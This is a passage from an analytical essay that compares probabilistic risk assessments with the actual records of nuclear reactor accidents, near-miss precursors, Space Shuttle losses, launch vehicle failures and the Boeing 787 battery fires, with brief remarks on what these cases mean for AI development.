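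The weak point is Raju's cap of 50 on how many times safer reactors could have become since the industry began. None of the eight damaged cores was in an EPR or an AP1000, and Areva's figure implies that the EPR is about 740 times safer than the average reactor in Raju's record. His cap rules out such an improvement before any data are considered. If reactors at the end of 2012 had been as safe as Areva's figure, and 50 times safer than the first reactors, the expected number of damaged cores over the industry's whole history would be only about 0.14. Eight would then look impossible whether or not Areva's figure was right for the EPR. Raju notes that readers can choose another cap, but his extremely small probabilities depend on a cap of roughly this size.

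His argument does succeed against anyone who defends a figure like 1 in a million by pointing to the record of existing reactors. Even if the worldwide average were 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three melting accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been only about 1 in 2,000. Evidence that a new design is hundreds of times safer has to come from its design analysis, and the main summary of that analysis is the PRA whose reliability is in dispute.

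Raju also takes suppliers' behavior as a sign that the nuclear industry does not believe its own risk figures. Indian law capped compensation for a nuclear accident at about 25 billion rupees. At one accident in 10 million reactor-years, fair insurance against the whole sum would cost 2,500 rupees (then about $40) per reactor each year, yet foreign suppliers refused to accept even partial liability. However, they might also have been wary of the legal precedent.

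### The case for plant-by-plant models

Siu and colleagues object to all such pooling because reactors differ and change over time. The estimates analysts published after Fukushima varied with the reactors they pooled, from 1 in 10,000 for inland American reactors to 1 in 500 for boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima. PRAs for American boiling-water reactors alone differ by a factor of twenty.

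The estimates also differ in scope. Recent PRAs for 61 American reactors average about 1 in 20,000, the same as Rasmussen's figure. Siu and colleagues call the similarity largely coincidental, because the recent PRAs include fires, floods and earthquakes, for which Rasmussen's team gave no core-melt frequencies. They attribute the fall in the estimates since the 1990s partly to real changes at the plants and partly to better modelling.

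These are good reasons not to license a particular plant based on a world average, but they are a weaker defence of the PRA figures. If every major safety improvement makes the earlier record irrelevant, there will never be enough data to show that a PRA is wrong. American reactors ran for about 3,440 reactor-years after 1980 without another core melt. By the 3/n rule, that excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,150 per reactor-year, 17 times the average in the recent PRAs.

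Plant-specific models also reflect the habits of the people who build them. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared PRAs for eleven Japanese pressurised-water reactors with those for 26 American reactors of the same generation. For accidents that start inside the plant at full power, excluding internal flooding, the average estimated frequency was 2.5 in a million per year in Japan and 24 in a million in the United States. Differences in design and in the dates of the studies did not explain the gap. An earlier assessment had estimated that one major safety addition in Japan since Fukushima reduced the frequency by only about a factor of two. Narukawa and colleagues suspect a combination of causes, including more favourable failure data and modelling choices. In 2004, seven years before Fukushima, many of the Japanese plants had reported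 even lower figures.

### What the models of the day contained

At Three Mile Island, the pumps supplying feedwater stopped and a relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Rasmussen's team had already pointed out, against the prevailing view, that small leaks could matter more than the rupture of a large pipe, and had drawn attention to human error and the auxiliary feedwater system. Robert Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, wrote in *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (1983) that a PRA could readily predict the general sequence of events, but that PRAs did not model well how the operators made it worse. Benjamin and colleagues add that Rasmussen's estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling did not account for the poor diagnostic equipment in the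 control room.

At Chernobyl, operators preparing a test disabled safety systems and brought the reactor into an unstable state, and a power surge destroyed it. Rasmussen's team had not studied Soviet reactors of this type, and Benjamin and colleagues say the risk analyses that existed did not cover the operators' actions. Specialists call a harmful action an error of commission and a failure to act an error of omission. Omissions are easier to model because an analyst can go through the required tasks and estimate how often people skip each one, while there is no comparable list of the wrong actions an operator might take.

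At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off power from the grid and the tsunami flooded the backup equipment. Raju points out that the site lost 12 of its 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion per year. The loss was a common-cause failure like that of the two pumps in the invented plant, but much larger.

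Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a "known" risk, which leaves one accident from known risks in 15,000 reactor-years, close to Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000. This gives the forecast too much credit, because his team had not quantified the risk from external events such as earthquakes. Three Mile Island is a more natural choice, because it followed a kind of path that the study included, although the study modelled the operators' response poorly. Counting it instead also gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years. A single accident is weak evidence for any rate, but on either count the forecast was too low mostly because of kinds of accident that analysts had not modelled. The published error bars did not cover this source of error, known as completeness uncertainty.

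### Downer's charge that experts explain accidents away

There is reason to be suspicious of sorting accidents like this. The sociologist John Downer argues that after each accident experts find reasons why it does not discredit their calculations, so the method survives whatever happens. Much supports his argument. Experts can point out that Chernobyl was a Soviet design, that the operators at Three Mile Island did something nobody had modelled, that Fukushima was outside the scope of the 1975 study, and that engineers have since fixed the faults. Siu and colleagues even write that PRAs "do not make predictions", comparing a PRA to a gambler's knowledge that seven is the most likely total from two dice, which does not mean that the next roll will be a seven.

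Each of these explanations may be true, but if analysts can always use one, no accident could be evidence against an estimated core damage frequency. The comparison with dice does not help either, because nobody can test the frequency of reactor meltdowns the way a gambler can roll dice a thousand times to check whether sevens come up about a sixth of the time.

The best reply to Downer is that an explanation is legitimate if it leads to a new test of the method. Engineers who claim to have fixed the faults behind Three Mile Island should expect fewer serious losses of feedwater and other near misses in later years, a prediction that could prove wrong. Siu and colleagues also recommend comparing the causes in a PRA with those of a real accident, which can reveal errors even when the probabilities can't be tested. They accept that a large gap between PRA estimates and accident statistics should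 prompt analysts to re-examine their standard practices.

This is a good defence of PRA as a way to find weaknesses in a plant, but not as a way to estimate the total accident frequency. When accidents keep having causes the model omits, an analyst forecasting how often accidents will happen has to add a margin for those omissions. Benjamin and colleagues propose such a margin.

### Scoring near misses

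Near misses are common enough to provide some tests of nuclear risk forecasts. In 1978 a panel reviewing Rasmussen's work for the NRC recommended analysing such precursors by the same methods as accidents. The NRC set up a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

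For each event, an analyst estimates the conditional core damage probability, which is the probability of core damage given what had already gone wrong. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of feedwater, this is the probability that the remaining safeguards would fail. If a safeguard was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, the analyst also multiplies by the probability of a disturbance while the safeguard was out of action.

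The invented plant loses its normal feedwater once in ten years, and if both emergency pumps fail, the operators fail to cool the core by other means one time in a hundred. Suppose inspectors find that both pumps have been broken for a month. The score is

0.1 × 1/12 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00008.

If the normal feedwater had also failed during that month, the score would have been 0.01. Adding up the scores of all the events and dividing by the reactor-years gives

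core damage frequency ≈ (sum of scores) / (reactor-years).

A hundred events, each with a 1 percent chance of core damage, should produce one damaged core on average, so an analyst can learn about the risk from them even if all hundred ended safely.

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied the method to about 19,400 reports that American operators had filed between 1969 and 1979. They reviewed 529 in detail, identified 169 precursors and judged 52 of these significant. Human error contributed to about 38 percent of the significant precursors. They estimated a core damage frequency of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times Rasmussen's figure for core melt.

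Three Mile Island accounted for about half of this total. The other large contributors were a 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb shorted the power supply to instruments. Yet many of the individual rates, such as how often disturbances happened and how often safety functions failed, were within a factor of ten of the 1975 study's, so the parts of the model were again much more accurate than the total.

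### The dispute over the first results

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, assembled its own team and concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high. Minogue summarises its reasons, which vary in quality. INPO extended the operating record into 1982 without adding any precursors from the later years, which was bound to lower the average. It also gave credit for repairs made after Three Mile Island, although these could not have reduced the risk in the 1970s. Its better objections were that the event trees did not adequately reflect the equipment at actual plants and gave operators too little credit for improvising.

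The preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report had already suggested that the estimate could be two to three times too low or ten to a hundred times too high. After the reviews, the contractors lowered the estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 in 1,000.

PRAs published by then averaged about 3 in 10,000. Minogue judged the two sets of results "not inconsistent" after leaving out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, because he assumed that repairs had dealt with accidents of those kinds. Downer objects to this kind of exclusion. It removes the three worst surprises of the decade and assumes that no comparable ones remain. The early data favoured Minogue, since a preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, at about 1 in 4,000. But it covered only two years, and the 1980–81 edition of *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* had changed its methods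 in response to comments on the first. Minogue thought that the risk had probably fallen but would not say by how much.

### Near misses after Three Mile Island

Evidence for the improvement has since grown stronger. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, estimate that the frequency of core damage at American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below 1 in 10,000 and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 at plants with superior safety systems and low external hazards. They attribute the fall to new equipment and lessons from the accident. Rose and Sweeting counted known incidents and accidents and found a much smaller improvement, from about 1 per 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 0.4 per 100 in 2010. Both findings can be right, because a plain count gives a minor incident as much weight as a near disaster.

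Wheatley and colleagues also made rough estimates for other regions, keeping the contribution of the worst events separate:

| Region | Reactor-years | Without the worst events | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all years | 4,300 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,100 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States since 1980 | 3,440 | 1 in 17,000 | no such event |
| Northern and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1 in 9,100 | no such event |
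| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 740 (the 2011 tsunami) |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 1,100 (Chernobyl) |

One tsunami raised the estimate for Japan, South Korea and India almost tenfold. A record of near misses reveals recurring faults well but gives little warning of a rare cause that disables everything at once.

The estimates outside the United States are especially imprecise, because Wheatley and colleagues had to convert them from the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. A near miss cannot score above 3 on that scale, however close it came to disaster. For example, the tsunami that wrecked Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, a site with four reactors about ten kilometres away. One of Daini's four external power lines survived, skilled work by the operators prevented core damage, and the four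 reactors each scored 3.

Scoring an accident as certain because it happened inflates a risk estimate that also counts near misses. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a score of 1 because the core was damaged, but the relief valve might have closed and prevented the damage. Suppose ten events each have a 10 percent chance of core damage, and one of them does damage a core. Scoring all ten as 0.1 gives a total of 1, which is correct on average. Scoring the accident as 1 and the other nine as 0.1 gives 1.9. Wheatley and colleagues warn of this over-counting, which inflated the first American estimate by an unknown amount.

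### Whether near misses test a PRA independently

The failures in a precursor report happened, but the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed comes from a PRA model. Minogue said that the estimate depends more on extrapolation and less on observation the further an analyst goes along the path to core damage. He considered the programme most reliable for identifying which events deserved attention and least reliable for estimating the overall core damage frequency.

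Suppose a group of plants like the invented one loses normal feedwater ten times in 100 reactor-years, and the emergency pumps work every time. A PRA that treats the two pumps as independent scores each event at 0.000001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100 million. Adding the ten scores and dividing by 100 reactor-years gives 1 in a billion per year, the same as the PRA's estimate for this path. The true figure, which includes the shared cause, was a hundred times higher, but the scores would not show this.

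Suppose instead that both pumps failed on one of the ten occasions. That event alone scores 0.01, and the estimate rises to 1 in 10,000 per year. The PRA's estimate for such a double failure was once in a million attempts, so a single one is strong evidence that the PRA is wrong. Near misses can therefore reveal errors about safeguards that fail, but where safeguards hold, the score repeats the model's assumptions. An AI developer that used its own risk model to score its incident records would face the same limitation. The agreement between recent PRAs and recent precursor estimates in the United States is thus weaker evidence that the PRAs are accurate than it seems, although the shortage of severe near misses is evidence that safeguards rarely fail together.

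Precursors also show what state the safeguards were in when something went wrong, which PRAs can misjudge. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the standard calculation multiplies the frequency of disturbances by the share of time that safeguards are unavailable, as if the two were independent. If safeguards are down 1 percent of the time, but disturbances are three times as frequent during those periods, perhaps because maintenance causes both, then almost 3 percent of disturbances occur while safeguards are down. The standard calculation underestimates how often this happens by nearly a factor of three. A large enough set of precursor reports would show that disturbances are more frequent when safeguards are down.

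Wheatley and colleagues report that 30 percent of the American precursors of non-negligible significance between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the NRC's PRA models. The share of risk the models missed could be higher or lower, because the missing events could have had high or low scores. Analysts have to extend the model before they can score such an event, so its score depends partly on the PRA, but the discovery that it was missing does not depend on any probability in the model. The NRC (1999) described the precursor programme as a "partial check" on the accident scenarios that PRAs rank highest, but the programme has been most useful for finding scenarios that PRAs omit.

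## Space and aviation forecasts compared with losses

In the 1960s, NASA analysts estimated that the Apollo programme had less than a 5 percent chance of success. Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA's administrator felt "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work.

Apollo crews then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and nobody died in space. If each attempt had had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least six successes in seven would have been about 1 in 10 million. Jones credits the great effort engineers made once they knew the danger. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) instead attributes the low estimate to the analysts' use of deliberately pessimistic failure rates for the subsystems. Such pessimism compounds across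 the steps of a mission. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, the mission has an 82 percent chance of success, but an analyst who cautiously enters 86 percent for each step will get less than 5 percent.

NASA had good reason to distrust the estimate, but it also abandoned the method. For the Space Shuttle it relied mainly on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each part failed. Parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle went on a Critical Items List, and each needed a waiver before it could fly. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) concluded that engineers used the waivers to justify accepting designs "as is", with little effort to remove the ways they could fail. A review after the *Challenger* accident expanded the list from 2,369 items to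 4,686. The list contained no probabilities, so managers could not tell from it which items mattered most or how dangerous the whole vehicle was.

### Shuttle forecasts before and after the losses

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. *Challenger* broke up after launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, and *Columbia* broke up during re-entry in February 2003, on the 113th. Estimates of the chance of such a loss differed by a factor of almost 3,000:

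| Date | Who made the estimate | Method | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | J. H. Wiggins Company | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| December 1983 | Weatherwax and Colglazier | The Wiggins approach with more failure data | 1 in 35 |
| By 1986 | NASA management | Judgement | 1 in 100,000 |
| By 1986 | Working engineers | Judgement | About 1 in 100 |
| Before the 1989 Galileo launch | Independent analysts | PRA of the ascent only | 1 in 78 |
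| 1995 | Analysts funded by NASA | First PRA covering ascent and landing | 1 in 131 (1 in 76 to 1 in 230) |
| 1998 | Unpublished | Similar to 1995, but less integrated | 1 in 234 |
| 2005 | NASA | Rough update after *Columbia* | About 1 in 100 |
| 2006 | NASA | Full PRA | 1 in 67 (1 in 45 to 1 in 100) |
| 2009 | NASA | Full PRA, with credit for repairs in orbit | 1 in 85 (1 in 59 to 1 in 123) |

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman compared management's figure with the engineers'. He pointed out that at management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 2005 figure comes from The New York Times (2005), which quoted a NASA spokesman as saying the estimated danger had risen because the agency understood the craft better.

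Secondary accounts disagree about some of these entries. A chart in the 2014 paper by Benjamin and colleagues dates the 1995 study to 1985, so it looks like a forecast made before either accident. A longer version of the paper corrects this, but its text dates the Wiggins study to 1982, although the report it cites is from July 1981. FlightGlobal gives the estimate before *Challenger* as 1 in 10,000, while Paté-Cornell and Dillon give one in several thousand.

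It is also unclear what management's 1 in 100,000 referred to. Feynman reports it for both the whole vehicle and the main engines, while Jones reports it for a solid rocket booster. These figures cannot all be right, because a vehicle is at least as likely to fail as any part that can destroy it.

Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68. If the true rate had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 1 in a million. If it had been within the Wiggins range, the chance would have been between 1 in 11,000 and just under 1 percent. At Weatherwax and Colglazier's 1 in 35, about four losses would be expected, with a 26 percent chance of two or fewer, so their estimate is well within the range consistent with the record. But two losses are consistent with any average rate between about 1 in 21 and 1 in 380, so they cannot show whether 1 in 35 was closer to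 the true rate than the engineers' 1 in 100.

The later estimates have to be tested against the flights that came after them, because the people who made them already knew about *Challenger*. About 60 flights followed the 1995 study, and one ended in disaster. The study's estimate of 1 in 131 per flight implied a 37 percent chance of at least one loss over that many flights. About 40 flights followed the 1998 study, whose estimate implied a 16 percent chance. Neither forecast did badly, although one accident is a weak test.

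Hamlin and colleagues wrote that their 2009 Shuttle estimate of 1 in 85 agreed closely with the flight history of two losses in 129 flights. This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because the analysts built the model using what NASA learned from both accidents. The estimate also described the improved Shuttle of 2009, whereas the historical loss rate averaged in all the earlier, more dangerous versions.

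### How the low estimates arose

NASA had the data for a realistic estimate before *Challenger*. According to Jones, one early study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The US Air Force complained that analysts had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, apparently on the sponsor's instructions. Feynman reports that the range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials pointed out that these rockets were unmanned. They argued that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or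 that it ought to be.

Feynman estimated the risk of main engine failure with a few lines of arithmetic. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. With three failures in the second half, he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, giving a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting known but unsolved problems. The manufacturer's engineers put the total risk at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and management at 1 in 100,000. In 2009, after more than two decades of further improvements, the full PRA put the chance of a catastrophic engine failure at 1 in 652 per mission. No main engine destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights, which is unsurprising at that rate.

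Jones argues that the decision to stop risk analysis during Apollo was the fundamental cause of the *Challenger* accident, because designers accepted dangers that the analysis would have revealed. For example, the Shuttle had no launch escape system, and its crew sat beside the rockets instead of above them. Jones's argument explains the Shuttle's design better than it explains the launch decisions of the 1980s. By the end of 1983, an analysis had estimated the risk at 1 in 35, but management was still using a figure thousands of times lower.

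### Running the mature model backwards

Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA had a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and thirty years of flight experience. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used them to make retrospective estimates of how dangerous earlier flights had been. Hamlin changed the current PRA model to represent the Shuttle's design and procedures at a chosen flight, then recalculated the chance of losing the crew and vehicle.

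The estimated risk for the first flight was 1 in 12, a figure that *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) also reports. Benjamin and colleagues' chart shows a risk of 1 in 10 for a later flight. The first four flights carried two astronauts in ejection seats, which may explain why the first was slightly safer than some later ones. By the 133rd mission, the estimate had fallen to 1 in 90.

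About 70 percent of the estimated risk on the first flight came from debris striking the heat shield, the kind of failure that later destroyed *Columbia*, and failure of a solid rocket motor, the kind that later destroyed *Challenger*. When a member of Benjamin's team replaced the probabilities of these failures in the list of accident scenarios with the much lower modern ones, the total estimate fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42.

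According to Hamlin, the shuttle's risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40 percent. It later rose by about 80 percent, after NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, in response to a directive from the US workplace safety agency, and more debris began to hit the orbiter. Changes after *Columbia* cut the risk by about 35 percent.

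A chart by Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, labels Hamlin's curve "actual" and the earlier forecasts "predicted", but Hamlin's curve is also the output of a model. The 1 in 12 chance of disaster in 1981 is an estimate rather than an observed rate, because the Shuttle flew its first mission only once, and that flight succeeded.

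Hamlin's figures may be too high. If the risk was 1 in 10 on each of the first 24 flights, the chance of completing them all safely was 8 percent. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the retrospective results, which implies about 6.5 expected losses over all 135 flights. The chance of two or fewer would then be only about 4 percent. The curve is a rough fit, and NASA may have been lucky, but hindsight could also have inflated the estimates. Analysts who know which two dangers caused disasters will give those dangers high probabilities, and may still underestimate equally serious dangers that never caused a loss.

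The record of other rockets makes a high early risk plausible. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted the first and second flights of new American launchers built by experienced developers and found that 15 of 151 failed, or about 1 in 10. Their count includes failed missions as well as destroyed vehicles, so it is not directly comparable with the Shuttle figure, but it does not depend on a fault tree.

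### Eroded seals and broken foam

NASA had warnings of both accidents. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists every flight on which a booster had trouble sealing in its hot gas. There were 14 among the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last, including all of the final ten. (This is a broader count than the one used in the statistical models of O-ring erosion.)

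Officials treated the flights that survived as evidence that the seals were safe. On one earlier mission, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius, so NASA claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam should not crack at all, so the crack shows that the design has failed and that there is no safety factor.

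NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, in which the depth varied with the heat raised to the power 0.58, an exponent chosen to fit measurements on a similar material. Some measurements were twice as high as the fitted curve and others half as high, so this scatter alone meant that erosion could easily be double the prediction. The model also could not predict how strong the gas jet would be, because that depended on holes in the putty protecting the ring.

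Scoring these flights as precursors would have suggested a much higher risk. If each of the 14 sealing problems had even a 1 percent chance of becoming a disaster, the expected number of disasters was 0.14 in 24 flights, or about 1 in 170 per flight. To keep the risk at 1 in 100,000, the chance for each problem would have had to be below about 1 in 58,000, and nobody understood the erosion well enough to claim that. By the 3/n rule, the 24 successes ruled out only loss rates above about 1 in 8. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a Bayesian analysis by Kaplan, which found that the near misses before *Challenger* could have indicated a much higher probability of failure.

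Feynman found the same habit in the certification of the main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. US aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades cracked, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which it had found the earliest cracks. It then justified the smaller safety margin by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, which meant that no engine had failed.

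In the early 1990s, NASA commissioned a PRA of the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles. The analysts found that 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of the tile risk, and that some of the risk came from foam insulation breaking off the fuel tank. Paté-Cornell and Dillon repeated the warning in 2001, noting that one NASA centre managed the tank and another the tiles. Two years later, foam from the tank broke *Columbia*'s heat shield. It struck panels of a different material on the front edge of the wing, so the analysts had identified the source of the danger but not the part of the heat shield that failed. Benjamin and colleagues add that NASA's models of foam damage to the wing edge had not been validated over the full range of flight conditions.

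The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance. In her account, managers followed the rules, recorded the erosion as an acceptable risk, and sincerely believed that it was. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this reversed the burden of proof, so that engineers who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. The engineers who opposed launching *Challenger* could not show this the night before its last flight.

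### How much risk the models miss

If a careful PRA still misses dangers like these, an analyst could try to estimate how much it misses. Benjamin and colleagues divide a system's total risk into known risk, which a good PRA would include at the time, and risk that is unknown or underappreciated. Both Shuttle accidents belong to the underappreciated kind, because engineers knew that cold could harm the seals and that foam could hit the orbiter. The quantity of interest is the ratio

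K = total risk / known risk.

The Shuttle analysis used Hamlin's curve as the total risk and removed the risk that the two accidents had revealed to get the known risk. K was about 5 just before the *Challenger* accident and still about 3 before the 87th flight.

They also studied three families of rockets. Nobody had done a PRA for the early rockets, so they used launch records to calculate each family's failure rate over the launches up to its tenth failure. Atlas, for example, had its first ten failures in 19 flights, an initial rate of 0.53. They judged from the shape of each record how much of the early failure rate came from known causes.

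| Launcher | K in early flights | Known risk at the start, relative to mature risk | Loss probability at the start of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | 10 | 2.0 times | 0.72 |
| Atlas | 3 | 1.6 times | 0.43 |
| Delta | 1 | 1.7 times | 0.36 |
| Space Shuttle | 5 | About 2 times | 0.13 |

Soviet engineers developed Soyuz and Molniya under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War. Delta's designers faced few surprises because they started from an existing rocket, Thor, which had failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

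Benjamin and colleagues found that the total loss probability fell at a similar rate for all four. After x flights it was roughly

P(x) = P(0) × e^(−0.018x),

which halves about every 40 flights. They explain this by a policy common to all the programmes, which was to fix each new cause of failure as soon as it appeared.

That explanation ties improvement to the number of failures more than the number of flights. By the formula, Soyuz and Molniya would have had about 20 failures in their first 40 flights and the Shuttle between three and four. The Shuttle actually had one. If engineers learn mainly from failures, programmes with such different numbers of failures have no obvious reason to improve at the same pace per flight. Hamlin also says that the Shuttle's risk did not follow the smooth exponential decline of traditional reliability models, so the curve does not show the long periods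 without improvement. The figure of 40 flights describes rockets that often failed. If a system fails once in a million uses, its first 40 would probably give engineers no failures to learn from.

### A margin from zero to nine

Benjamin and colleagues turn these ratios into a margin for a new system, equal to K − 1. An analyst multiplies the known risk by the margin to get the missing risk, then adds the two:

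| Margin | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | All four launchers after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, open management, familiar technology | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management, new technology or scale | Atlas |
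| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety first and open management | The Shuttle, if safety had come first |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management, new technology | The Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond experience | Soyuz and Molniya |

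With a margin of 4, a developer who has to keep total risk within 1 in 100 would need a PRA result of 1 in 500 or better. In 2014, NASA's safety advisers urged the agency to keep a "healthy margin" of this kind for its next large rocket.

Other evidence supports the general size of the margins. For launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1999, 28 percent of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7 percent of all launches. Electrical and aircraft equipment and US Army systems also improved greatly after entering service. After allowing for better technology, Benjamin and colleagues estimate K at about 6 for hydro-mechanical devices and 3 for the Army systems. They consider a margin of 4 typical for a complex system with little operating history.

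The table's individual rows are much weaker. Most rest on a single launcher, and one rests on a hypothetical Shuttle programme that put safety first. Delta's K of 1 implies a margin of 0, but the table gives such systems a margin of about 1. The higher margin may be sensible caution, but it does not come from the data. For the early rockets, the split between known and unknown risk is a judgement, because there was no PRA to compare with the record.

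Hindsight also affects the categories. Someone who knows that Soyuz failed often can easily call its time pressure "extreme" and Atlas's "moderate". A better test would have several people rate the management and technology of many programmes without knowing how they turned out. The margin of 0 after 125 flights is particularly hard to check on the Shuttle, which flew only ten more times after that. *Columbia* broke up on flight 113, when a manager might reasonably have thought the vehicle was mature.

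A margin also cannot correct an estimate that was not derived properly. Multiplying management's 1 in 100,000 by ten, the most the table allows, gives 1 in 10,000, which is still only about 1/150 of the observed loss rate. Benjamin and colleagues say that their factors apply only to a full PRA whose known risks are consistent with experience of similar systems. A further question, which matters for AI, is whether a developer of a new kind of technology could use such margins at all.

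Cross and Vesely start from how often each part of a new rocket has failed, which avoids splitting risk into known and unknown. They estimate that a hypothetical rocket with five liquid-fuel engines and two solid motors has a 13 percent chance of failing on its first flight. The estimate falls to 9 percent when they give credit for motors and upper-stage engines that have already flown successfully. The method still relies on judgement about how much credit a part deserves, and they warn that new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

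### The Boeing 787 battery

Airliners have a far better record than rockets, but a forecast for one new airliner component proved wrong early in its service. The Boeing 787 was the first airliner to use large lithium-ion batteries. Before certification, Boeing estimated that a battery would vent smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries failed within nine days. One caught fire in a Japan Airlines aircraft parked in Boston, and the other forced an All Nippon Airways flight to make an emergency landing in Japan, after which regulators grounded the fleet.

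At Boeing's estimated rate, 100,000 hours would produce at most 0.01 such events on average, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 20,000. The observed rate was at least 200 times the estimate. Two events are too few to determine the true rate precisely, but chance is a poor explanation for a gap this large.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells, which overheated and caused neighbouring cells to overheat too. Boeing had considered internal short circuits, but assumed in its safety assessment that one would make a single cell vent without spreading or causing a fire. The NTSB faulted Boeing for not designing against the most severe effects of a short circuit, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for not noticing the omission during certification. In the terms used for reactors, Boeing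 had treated the cells' failures as independent when one failing cell could disable them all.

Boeing added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft. When a cell failed in a parked 787 in Tokyo a year later, the damage did not spread through the battery. The new design did not depend on knowing exactly how often cells would fail.

### Why airliners became reliable

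John Downer, who accused nuclear experts of explaining accidents away, argues that no test or analysis could establish in advance a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. He thinks manufacturers made airliners that safe by keeping much the same design for decades, flying it in enormous numbers and investigating every crash, rather than by calculation. Because a new model differs little from the last, engineers can carry over both the lessons and the statistics.

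The 787 battery fits this account because the forecast failed where Boeing had departed from familiar technology. Delta's smooth start after Thor also fits. But the launch record shows that even small changes can bring new failures. Cross and Vesely counted a rocket as new even if only its engine, upper stage or set of boosters was different, and 1 in 10 early flights of the rockets they counted as new failed.

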